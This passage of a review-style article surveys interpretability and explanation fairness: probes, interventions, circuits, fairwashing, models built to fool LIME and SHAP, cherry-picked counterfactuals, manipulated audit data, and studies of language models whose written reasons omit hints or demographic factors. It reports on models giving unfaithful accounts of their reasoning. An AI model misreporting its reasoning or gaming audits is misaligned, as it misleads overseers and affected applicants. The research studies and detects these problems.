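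$$\hat p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

No layer of the trained model was significantly better than the random copies.

Probes did identify parts of speech better from the trained model's middle layers than from the random copies. In another test, probes predicted the location of a place from a language model's activations. Much of this information was already in the numbers that represent each word before the first layer, where the probe explained about 45% of the variation in location. It still explained about 38% after all the randomised layers, but clearly more than that in the last layers of the trained model.

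Random layers scramble information without destroying it, which explains most of these results. For the same reason, a successful probe is poor evidence that a network discriminates. In a segregated town, a probe could probably recover an applicant's race from the activations of any network that receives her postcode, even one with random weights. This would show that the network contains information about race, but not that it uses that information.

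Interventions are meant to close this gap by testing whether changing an internal state changes the output, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that they can fail too. Since a result may be spread across many units, researchers often transform a layer's activations with a reversible map, swap part of the transformed activations and map them back. They usually use only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues examine what happens if any reversible map is allowed.

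They prove that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

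Roughly, the map itself can carry out the algorithm. Each input produces a distinct state in every layer, so a flexible enough map can identify the inputs from those states, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and put the network in a state that produces that answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

A theorem about arbitrary maps might not matter if nobody could find such maps in practice, so the researchers trained some. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names, then picks the right one. With a flexible map, this algorithm matched language models with random weights at an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, although those models couldn't do the task. The largest model tested began to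 learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave near-perfect results at every stage of training. The score for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. When they tested a map on names it had not seen in training, its IIA was low. Testing on new kinds of cases can therefore expose a map that has memorised its answers, but it can't show that a map that passes is the only one.

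### When the intervention creates the effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that, with linear maps, a swap can change a model's output by activating a normally dormant path, leading researchers to mistake something they created for something the model uses.

An invented example shows how. Suppose a lender's network contains two numbers, $u$ and $w$. The first is 4 if the applicant's postcode is on a list and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every applicant, but the later layers would refuse anyone whose $w$ was above 1. The postcode has no influence on any decision. A researcher now looks at the diagonal direction between $u$ and $w$, and copies the position along it from a listed applicant, at $(4,0)$, to an unlisted one, at $(0,0)$. The unlisted applicant's state becomes

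$$(0,0)+\frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(2,2).$$

Her $w$ is now 2, so the network refuses her. No real application ever changes $w$, so postcodes don't affect real decisions through this direction, even though the refusal makes it look as though they do.

Makelov and colleagues report such directions in language models on two tasks, completing sentences with names and recalling facts. In the names task they also found a direction that the model does use, and confirmed it with further experiments on the mechanism, so they don't reject the method altogether.

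Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues suspect an illusion if the effect of a swap shrinks a lot when they restrict the swap to the part of the direction that affects later layers. Wu and colleagues apply this test to a toy network from Makelov and colleagues, which has three hidden units. The first and third copy the input, the second is always 0, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Both sides agree that the third unit carries the signal. Changing its value from 1 to 5 raises the output from 1 to 5, but the restricted swap raises it only to 1.8, so the test would wrongly cast suspicion on the correct explanation.

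Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from real models weak. In the names task, the suspicious directions had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of at most 4.2%, while the model got 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues think the search failed to find any structure, rather than finding a false one. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction may have learned only to return the second fact's answer.

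These are good objections to the test and to some of the experiments, but they don't remove the basic problem. In the lender example, the swap works perfectly, but the explanation is still wrong about how the network treats real applicants. Wu and colleagues value IIA because it measures how well an explanation lets us control a model. They say that an algorithm with an IIA of 100% is faithful to the network's behaviour under the interventions performed. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the two sides want explanations for different purposes.

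We may not need a unique explanation to predict and control a model. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to stop a model from refusing certain people can use any intervention that reliably works. But someone who has already been refused wants to know what happened in her case. Controlling the model through a direction doesn't show that the direction played a part in her refusal. In the lender example, running the network normally with a different postcode on the form would show that the postcode makes no difference.

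### Larger networks

Another reply to Méloux and colleagues is that toy networks may not represent large ones. The researchers accept this possibility, but say that anyone who relies on it should explain why the ambiguity would disappear in large networks.

Recent work on language models suggests that searching inside a network may not yield a single explanation for its decision. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits, or sets of connections, can reproduce the same behaviour almost exactly while overlapping little. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the network that many of them must add up to nearly the same final signal. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences between these signals don't change it.

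*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied pre-trained language models from three families. It took the group of neurons that a researcher would normally report as the explanation of an answer and tested every subset of that group. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The theorem might suggest the opposite pattern, but the two results are compatible because the theorem concerns circuits anywhere in the network, while the experiment covered only subsets of one small group. The experiment gives some hope of finding a single explanation for clear-cut decisions, but several circuits may fit a borderline case, such as a loan application that could go either way.

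The same study found that setting neurons' activations to zero led to completely different conclusions about those neurons than replacing the activations with values from other inputs.

How useful a circuit is as an explanation also depends on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined five language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Circuits made of large components were similar across examples of a task, but also across different tasks, so they are little help in explaining how a model does any particular task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples of it. A neuron-level explanation of why a model refused one applicant might therefore not apply to the next, even if the model refused both.

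### A model's account of its own arithmetic

Internal evidence can contradict an explanation without establishing which one should replace it. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and used it to trace which features led to the answer. They found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and combining the two results gave 95.

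When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, and most readers would believe it, but it is only partly right. The model did combine the last digits, but the trace shows that it made a rough estimate of the whole sum instead of carrying and adding the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same features as when they gave the model only the sum, so a change of method between the two prompts is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

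The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to add separately, without being shown the steps. If so, a model can produce a rationalisation without hiding anything. A language model that refuses loans could likewise have learned from bank letters what a reason for refusal looks like, whatever its own basis for refusing.

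The trace is incomplete, which limits what it can show. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published a selection of those successes. The substitute doesn't reproduce the model perfectly, so they treat each trace as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the model itself. In one test, the model was completing an academic citation whose year depended on adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. When they replaced the feature for that sum with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the table of last digits influences the model's answers. The evidence that the model never carries a 1 is weaker, because a carrying step could be in a part of the computation that the trace missed. According to a later post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, the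 original traces left out how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. Adding this confirmed some of the earlier hypotheses and revealed mechanisms the researchers had not expected.

The same tools sometimes support a model's account of its reasoning and sometimes cast doubt on it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, it had internal features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that left no trace the researchers could find. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the suggested result.

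## Demonstrations that an unfair model can be given a fair-looking explanation

A language model can misdescribe how it added two numbers without anyone meaning to deceive. Lenders and employers, however, may have a motive to deceive, because the law restricts decisions based on race or sex and a reassuring explanation could keep a regulator from looking further. To test how far a dishonest company could get, researchers have built discriminatory models and tried to give them innocent explanations. *Fairwashing* named the practice of promoting the false impression that a company's models are fair.

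### Choosing a flattering surrogate

Many simple models can imitate a complex one about equally well, so a company can generate a large number of surrogates and publish the one that looks fairest. *Fairwashing* measures unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions,

$$\big|P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)\big|,$$

where $\hat y=1$ is a favourable decision and $s$ marks the group. In model rationalisation, the company answers a whole group of complainants with one simple model, which imitates its decisions about all of them but has a smaller gap. In outcome rationalisation, it answers a single complainant. The simple model then has to imitate only the decisions about people similar to her, again with a smaller gap.

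Suppose a lender's model approves 30 of 50 applicants from one group (60%) and 20 of 50 from another (40%). A surrogate agrees with it on 90 of the 100 applicants, so its fidelity is 90%. But the surrogate rejects five people in the first group whom the lender approved, and approves five in the second group whom the lender rejected. It therefore approves 25 from each group and shows no gap, although the lender's approval rates still differ by 20 percentage points.

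Five refused applicants in the second group could notice that the published rules would have approved them. Outcome rationalisation removes this clue, because the surrogate must reproduce the decision the complainant received.

To find such surrogates, the researchers wrote a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules. It looks for lists with a low value of

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement}+\beta\times\text{unfairness}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules},$$

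where disagreement is the share of cases in which the rules and the original model differ. Raising $\beta$ makes the search care more about looking fair and less about imitating the model. From the lists it found, the researchers kept those with at most half the model's unfairness and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

The researchers tested this on two models. The first used American census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and its predictions had a gap of 13 points between men and women among the complainants. The rules chosen to explain it agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases and had a gap of 5.8 points. The second predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, with a gap of 17 points between racial groups. The rules chosen for this model reduced the gap to 8 points but agreed with the model in only 74.8% of cases, so an auditor who required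 90% agreement would have rejected them.

The researchers also ran an auditing tool that ranks inputs by their influence. Gender ranked second in the income model and last in its surrogate. Race ranked fifth in the reoffending model and thirteenth in its surrogate.

Single complaints were easier to answer, because a surrogate then has to fit only one small neighbourhood rather than everybody. The researchers looked at 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction and in whose neighbourhoods the income model favoured men by more than a small margin. With the strongest preference for fairness, the program found a surrogate for every woman that gave her the same prediction and showed no gap between men and women among the people most similar to her.

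### New cases and new models

A surrogate tailored to one set of complainants might fail on others, which would give auditors a simple test. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, checked this on four datasets, with four kinds of complex model and three kinds of surrogate. Their surrogates could show less than half the model's unfairness and still have high fidelity. For logistic regressions, it was above 92% on the census data, 96% on records of a bank's marketing calls, 81% on the COMPAS reoffending data and 90% on credit-card defaults. (The credit-card result is less impressive than it looks, because the original models' approval gaps were only two or three points.)

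When the researchers applied the surrogates to people outside the group of complainants, their fidelity and unfairness changed little. An auditor who tests the explanations on a held-back set of cases would therefore miss most of the manipulated ones.

The misleading explanations could also be reused for other models. A surrogate built to imitate a neural network's income predictions agreed with the network 95% of the time, and with three other kinds of model 94%, 95% and 93% of the time. This is expected, since accurate models trained on the same data usually agree about most people. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the old misleading explanation. The transfer did not always work, and some combinations of model and fairness measure exceeded the limit on unfairness.

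Fidelity doesn't reveal the manipulation, so Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring how much manipulation a given level of fidelity allows. They compute the range of unfairness among surrogates that reach that level. In the example of the two groups, each changed decision moves one group's approval rate by two points. The gap can therefore range from 0 to 40 points at 90% fidelity, where up to ten decisions can change, but only from 16 to 24 points at 98%, where up to two can. (A short rule list can't change an arbitrary set of ten decisions, so the range in practice would be narrower.) The range was wider for the census data than for COMPAS, which matches the researchers' finding that the census model was easier to disguise.

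Requiring high fidelity does little to protect small groups. Suppose only ten of the 100 applicants belong to the second group, and the model approves four of them and 54 of the other 90. The rates are again 40% and 60%. A surrogate that approves two more people from the second group closes the gap and still has 98% fidelity.

The range also can't show whether a particular company used its freedom to choose a surrogate to make its model look fairer. An auditor needs evidence about the surrogate the company published to determine that.

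### Looking at where the surrogate is wrong

The surrogate's mistakes in the first example all go against the first group and in favour of the second. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues use this pattern to detect fairwashing. The table compares that surrogate with an invented honest one that also makes ten mistakes, but at the same rate in both groups.

| | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
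|---|---|---|
| First group: lender's approvals it repeats | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| First group: lender's refusals it turns into approvals | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Second group: lender's approvals it repeats | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Second group: lender's refusals it turns into approvals | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rates | 58% and 42% | 50% and 50% |

The honest surrogate also understates the gap, at 16 points instead of 20. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this is no accident. If a surrogate repeats a share $T$ of the model's approvals and turns a share $F$ of its refusals into approvals, and both shares are equal across the groups, then

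$$\text{surrogate's gap}=(T-F)\times\text{model's gap}.$$

Here $T-F$ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. They conclude that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely while the original model is unfair. Strictly, this follows only for imperfect surrogates whose errors fall equally on both groups. A surrogate that erred against the second group could show the full gap or exaggerate it. The conclusion still holds in practice, because a smaller gap in the surrogate doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

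Their detector, FRAUD-Detect, computes the rates in the table for each group, measures how far they diverge, and raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds a threshold. It needs the lender's decisions, each person's group and the ability to run the surrogate, but not access to the lender's model. In one COMPAS experiment, halving the surrogate's gap made the divergence four times as large.

A company that knows about the detector can search for a surrogate that stays under the threshold. For a COMPAS model with a gap of 21.4 points, a surrogate with no gap at all escaped detection at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap that escaped detection was 10.7 points, so the company could still hide half of the disparity. An even stricter threshold could lead to false accusations against honest companies whose surrogates are merely inaccurate.

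The auditor could also ignore the surrogate and count the lender's decisions. This would reveal the disparity that the surrogate conceals, with approval rates of 60% and 40%, but not whether the lender meant to mislead anyone. The count is less reliable if the auditor has data only on people who complained, because they are unlikely to be typical applicants.

### Behaviour on people who don't exist

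LIME and SHAP rely on altered applications, many of which describe people unlike any real applicant, and a model can treat these applications differently from real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that exploit this. The models decided by race or gender alone on real records, but used a harmless feature on the unrealistic ones.

The researchers used the COMPAS and German loan data, along with records of 1,994 American communities and their crime rates. The table gives the share of test cases in which the manipulation kept the protected attribute from ranking first in the explanation. For unrealistic records, the model relied on one harmless input in some versions and on a combination of two in another.

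| Dataset | LIME, one harmless input | SHAP, one harmless input | SHAP, two harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | not tested |

In one COMPAS case, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the manipulation and zero afterwards, while a meaningless input that the researchers had added went from zero to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool, partly because its scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. SHAP spread this difference across several inputs, often including race, instead of assigning it all to one.

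The results for SHAP are weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that neither method flagged the protected attribute in any test case. The models built to fool SHAP also didn't always discriminate as intended, agreeing with the original biased model on 91% of the COMPAS test cases, 80% of the German loans and 75% of the communities. The models built to fool LIME agreed with the biased model every time, but they did not fool SHAP.

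These models were extreme, since their decisions on real records depended only on race or gender. A table of outcomes by group would have revealed this immediately. The experiment is therefore a strong argument against certifying a model as fair on the basis of low LIME and SHAP scores for race, but it doesn't show that such a model would pass an ordinary audit of its decisions.

Explanations based on gradients, which often highlight the important regions of a picture, can also be manipulated. According to Aïvodji and colleagues, Heo and colleagues did this by changing the model, and Dombrowski and colleagues did it by changing the input picture. Slack and colleagues add that Dombrowski and colleagues could alter the highlighted regions at will with changes that people could not see. An auditor can guard against altered pictures by supplying her own, but that doesn't help if the company has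 changed the model.

### Scoring explanations on real records only

If unrealistic inputs are the weak point, one remedy is to judge explanations without them, as the AXE method does. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduced AXE, and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the manipulation of LIME and SHAP.

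AXE takes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest for an applicant and finds the real people most similar to her on those inputs alone. It then guesses the model's decision about her from the model's decisions about them. After repeating this for everyone in the data, it scores the explanations by the share of correct guesses. If the model decides by gender, its decisions about other people of the applicant's gender will predict her result very well, but its decisions about people with similar loan payments won't.

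Rawal and colleagues rebuilt ten of the manipulated models and used AXE to compare explanations that named the protected attribute with explanations that named the harmless inputs. The correct explanation scored higher all ten times. On the German loans, explanations naming gender scored 99% or 100%, and those naming the harmless input scored 68% or 69%. Because 69% of these applicants are men and the model decided by gender, always guessing the more common decision would also have scored about 69%.

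Two older measures did much worse. They alter the inputs listed as important or unimportant in an explanation and track how much the model's output changes, so they depend on the same kind of unrealistic records as LIME and SHAP. One gave a decoy the best score in three of the ten tests, and the other did so in seven.

AXE's perfect record comes from tests in which each model used one input and each explanation named one input. Rawal and colleagues say AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. But like conditional SHAP scores, it can't distinguish an input the model uses from one that predicts the model's decisions equally well. In the segregated town from the earlier example, AXE would score an explanation naming postcode the same as one naming race. Changing only an applicant's postcode or only their race might show which one the model uses, but the resulting applicant would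 be unrealistic, and a manipulated model could treat unrealistic applicants differently from realistic ones.

### Picking a convenient counterfactual

A company can use counterfactual explanations to deceive people even when everything it says is true. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman whose lender tells her it would have approved her with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. The lender does not tell her it would also have approved her if she had been a man. It had said it preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by its own rule it should have given her the one about gender.

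Hinns and colleagues say a company cherry-picks if it states how it generates and ranks counterfactuals, then reports any but the top-ranked one. A company can get around this definition by choosing the ranking after it has seen the results. In one of their examples, a lender rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. It would approve her if she earned €28,000 and were a man, or if she earned €26,000, had a permanent job and were a year older. Ranking by the number of changes favours the counterfactual that mentions gender, which needs two changes rather than three. Ranking by a standard measure of distance, with the entries rescaled to make them comparable, favours the other one, which has a distance of 1.025 rather than 1.044. Both rankings are reasonable, so the lender can announce whichever suits it.

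The researchers then simulated an audit of a model trained on the census data. The company in the simulation avoided any counterfactual involving sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor had all the code and the company's stated ranking. When the company claimed to rank counterfactuals by distance, she could see that some of its choices were not the best available. When it claimed to rank them by the number of changes, she found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but eight of the first 100 revealed that it had not followed that ranking. If she had drawn ten of those 100 at random, she would have had about a 42% chance of missing all eight.

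Random variation also helps a dishonest company avoid detection. In 100 paired comparisons, Hinns and colleagues ran a counterfactual search with and without a ban on changing the sensitive entries. In 25 of the pairs, explanations needed fewer changes on average with the ban, although it would be expected to make them longer. The search stops at the first change that works, so its results depend heavily on chance. An auditor who sees only the finished explanations, and knows nothing about the model or the search, would find it almost impossible to prove that the company withheld a better one.

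They recommend standard procedures and reproducible searches instead of trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. A regulator could, for example, require lenders to commit to a ranking before they see any counterfactuals. An auditor who can run the model could also bypass the explanations by changing "female" to "male" on each application and checking whether the decision changes.

A company can also rig the model so that the search for an explanation gives misleading results. Some methods start from the applicant's record and repeatedly make the small change that helps most until the model approves. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) explains that two almost identical starting points can then lead to very different answers. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that exploit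 this. To an auditor, members of both groups seemed to need equally large changes to get a better decision. But when their records were slightly altered, members of the favoured group were told to make much easier changes.

The explanations could all be correct in that each change would have produced an approval, but they misrepresent how much a person needs to change. If the form has only a few entries, an auditor could avoid this problem by trying many combinations of changes instead of following a single path from the applicant's record.

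### Audits that depend on the company

In these experiments, the researchers chose the data, built or trained the unfair models and produced the misleading explanations themselves. The results show that this can be done under those conditions, but not how often companies mislead people in these ways. Some of the manipulations are hard to detect, so a lack of known cases wouldn't be very reassuring.

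The nearest evidence from real companies concerns the data they give to auditors, not their explanations. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data service and its public interface during the 2024 European elections. Others found similar inconsistencies at Meta. A faulty data service could also produce such discrepancies, so they don't prove intent to deceive.

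A company that wants to look fair could doctor the sample of decisions it hands over. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) tested whether statistical checks would catch this. The checks easily caught methods that altered people's characteristics, but on three datasets they missed some other methods. On several datasets, a company generally could not raise the ratio of the groups' favourable-decision rates to 0.8, a common legal benchmark, without being caught. Larger samples can make manipulation easier to detect. On one dataset, it could go unnoticed in a sample of 10% of the records, but not in one of 20%.

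A company could also give the auditor access to a fair model and use a different one on the public. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only the answers from the company's audit service can't detect this if the answers meet the fairness standard, however many questions she asks. She needs a second source of data, such as the decisions that ordinary users receive.

In a simulation on the census data, women received favourable decisions at 24% of the rate for men. The company could appear to reach the 80% benchmark by changing about a third of women's unfavourable results in the audit service. With a budget of 750 queries, the auditor compared 127 of the service's answers with what users saw and detected the manipulation 70% of the time. She had to guess users' gender from their first names, which worked for 94.2% of them.

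The comparison assumes that the company can't recognise the auditor when she poses as an ordinary user. She also needs an independent estimate of how often the name-based guesses of gender are wrong. If the company supplies that estimate, it can exaggerate the error rate so that the answers it has changed look like ordinary wrong guesses.

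## Experiments that change one attribute and read the language model's reasons

A language model writes reasons along with its decision, and those reasons can leave out what mattered without anyone planning it, whereas a company that wants a misleading explanation of an ordinary model has to construct one. To test whether the reasons leave something out, researchers change one attribute of an application, such as the applicant's sex, and keep everything else the same. The model gives a decision and reasons for each version. If the decisions differ, the researchers check whether the reasons cite the attribute.

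Suppose a lender's language model approves Danielle and refuses Daniel, whose applications are otherwise identical. The letters explaining the two decisions discuss only income and missed payments. These are the same in both applications, so they can't explain the different decisions. If the same difference appears across many such pairs, the applicant's sex influences the model's decisions and the letters omit it.

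The model may only be imitating the reasons in bank letters, so this doesn't show that it intends to hide anything. Part of the letter may also be true. Missed payments may have counted against Daniel, but it would be false to say that only his finances mattered.

The result is harder to interpret if more than one thing changes. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a woman earned over $50,000 and cited her occupation. The prediction reversed when the researchers changed both her race and her marital status. The explanation was therefore a poor guide to the model's next answer, but the test doesn't show which change mattered. Even a new first name can suggest a different race or class as well as a different sex. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that prioritise emergency patients, therefore includes versions that change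 the patient's gender but keep the name, and others that swap the name for one of the same gender and race. It also measures how much the answers vary by chance, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, even at settings meant to prevent this.

### Hints in multiple-choice questions

The best-known early experiment is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. They ordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and supported whichever option the model had picked. Turpin and colleagues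 also used questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models frequently justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the feature that had influenced them.

Developers have since trained reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, which might make the written reasoning more faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

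Newer models often do better, although part of the improvement comes from the test. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of those cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in the earlier study. Young suggests more explicit hints, an update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement as possible reasons. Two ways of judging the same responses gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, so a single percentage from one study is weak evidence about a model.

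Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged a supposed leak of the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had previously chosen the same answer only 35.5% of the time. When researchers repeated the test on newer Claude models, including Claude Fable 5, all of them still followed hints, though less often than the older models had. The newer models followed wrong hints less often than right ones, and acknowledged wrong ones more often. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

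Young's most worrying result for applicants is that the acknowledgement appears much more often in the reasoning text than in the final answer. A rough keyword search found it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a lender that sends applicants only the final answer may be leaving out a factor that appears in its own records.

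### Job applications

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied the test to hiring. They gave models real résumés under different names and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, and in a simple set-up interview rates were almost the same across groups. When the researchers added details about a company, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. These differences always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

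In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision flipped with the candidate's apparent race or sex for 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge either attribute in any of those cases. Some of the 63 decisions may have flipped by chance, but faithful explanations would have cited race or sex in at least a few.

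The models also reacted to less direct signals. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, did better than those linked to Georgetown or Emory. An employer could truthfully tell a candidate that her race wasn't in the model's input, and searching the model's reasons for words like "Black" would find nothing. This comparison alone can't rule out that the college mattered for some other reason, such as prestige.

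### Factors that nobody thought to test

These experiments can find only the influences that researchers think of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision. It then rewrites applications in two versions, one that makes a factor more prominent and one that removes it, and the model under test decides on both. Another check discarded the 42% of candidate factors for which the rewriting seemed to have changed something else.

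The researchers call a factor an unverbalised bias if it shifts decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain and the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs whose decisions flipped. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it. "Bias" here means a systematic shift, which may or may not be unfair.

They check the first condition with McNemar's test, which ignores all pairs with matching decisions. Suppose a lender tests 1,000 pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex. In 60 pairs the model approves the woman and refuses the man, and in 30 it does the reverse. The effect is (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points. If sex made no difference, flips in both directions would be equally likely, and the test measures how far the counts depart from that:

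$$\frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30}=\frac{900}{90}=10.$$

The probability of getting a value this large by chance is about 0.0016. That is convincing if sex was the only factor tested, but someone who tests many factors will eventually find one that passes by luck. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of factors tested. This result would pass with 20 factors (a limit of 0.0025) but fail with 50 (a limit of 0.001).

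They tested seven models: two sizes of Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the effects that met both conditions.

| Task | Applications | Size of effects, in points | Models favouring women | Models favouring ethnic minorities | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 2.7 to 5.1 | 5 | 5 | Spanish (1 model) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 1.5 to 6.0 | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
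| University admissions | 1,500 | 2.6 to 6.0 | 3 | 4 | None |

All the effects of sex favoured women, and all the effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities, which matches Karvonen and Marks's results. The rewriting may still have introduced other differences. The hiring task also used only one job description, for a software engineer, and the direction of the effects could be different for another job, such as nursing.

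The religion result came from Claude Sonnet 4, which approved applicants of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, a single sentence about religious affiliation changed the decision. The model called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one response and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

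That figure should be compared with how often a perfectly faithful model would cite religion. The size of the effect and its p-value (about one in a million, over 2,500 pairs) imply that roughly 350 pairs flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 flipped by chance, about as many probably flipped by chance in the other direction, which leaves some 90 that flipped because of religion. A perfectly faithful model would then cite religion in about a quarter of the flipped pairs. On this estimate, the model left religion out about half the time when it mattered. The 30% threshold therefore has a weakness, because a factor could fall below it even if the model cited it every time it made a difference.

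Many influential factors were left off the list because the models openly cited them. In hiring, these included living near the job and having international experience. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models did and had no unverbalised biases in admissions, although Arcuschin and colleagues say the underlying biases still exist. To test the method, they instructed a model to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The method found 85% of the secret biases and never mistook an open one for a secret one.

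But the definition of "citing" includes dismissing a factor, so a model that wrote that religion was "not a factor" while religion shifted its decisions would be left off the list. A false denial is worse for the applicant than silence, and finding one requires a different test.

### Models that deny an influence

Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, asked the models directly whether gender had influenced their choices. They wrote 3,600 pairs of competing decisions in Chinese, covering family, work, education and public life. The two decisions in each pair favour different values, such as security and independence. In one version of the pair, a man proposes the first decision and a woman the second, and in the other they swap. The model has to support one decision and report whether gender influenced its choice directly, indirectly or not at all, or say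 that it can't tell.

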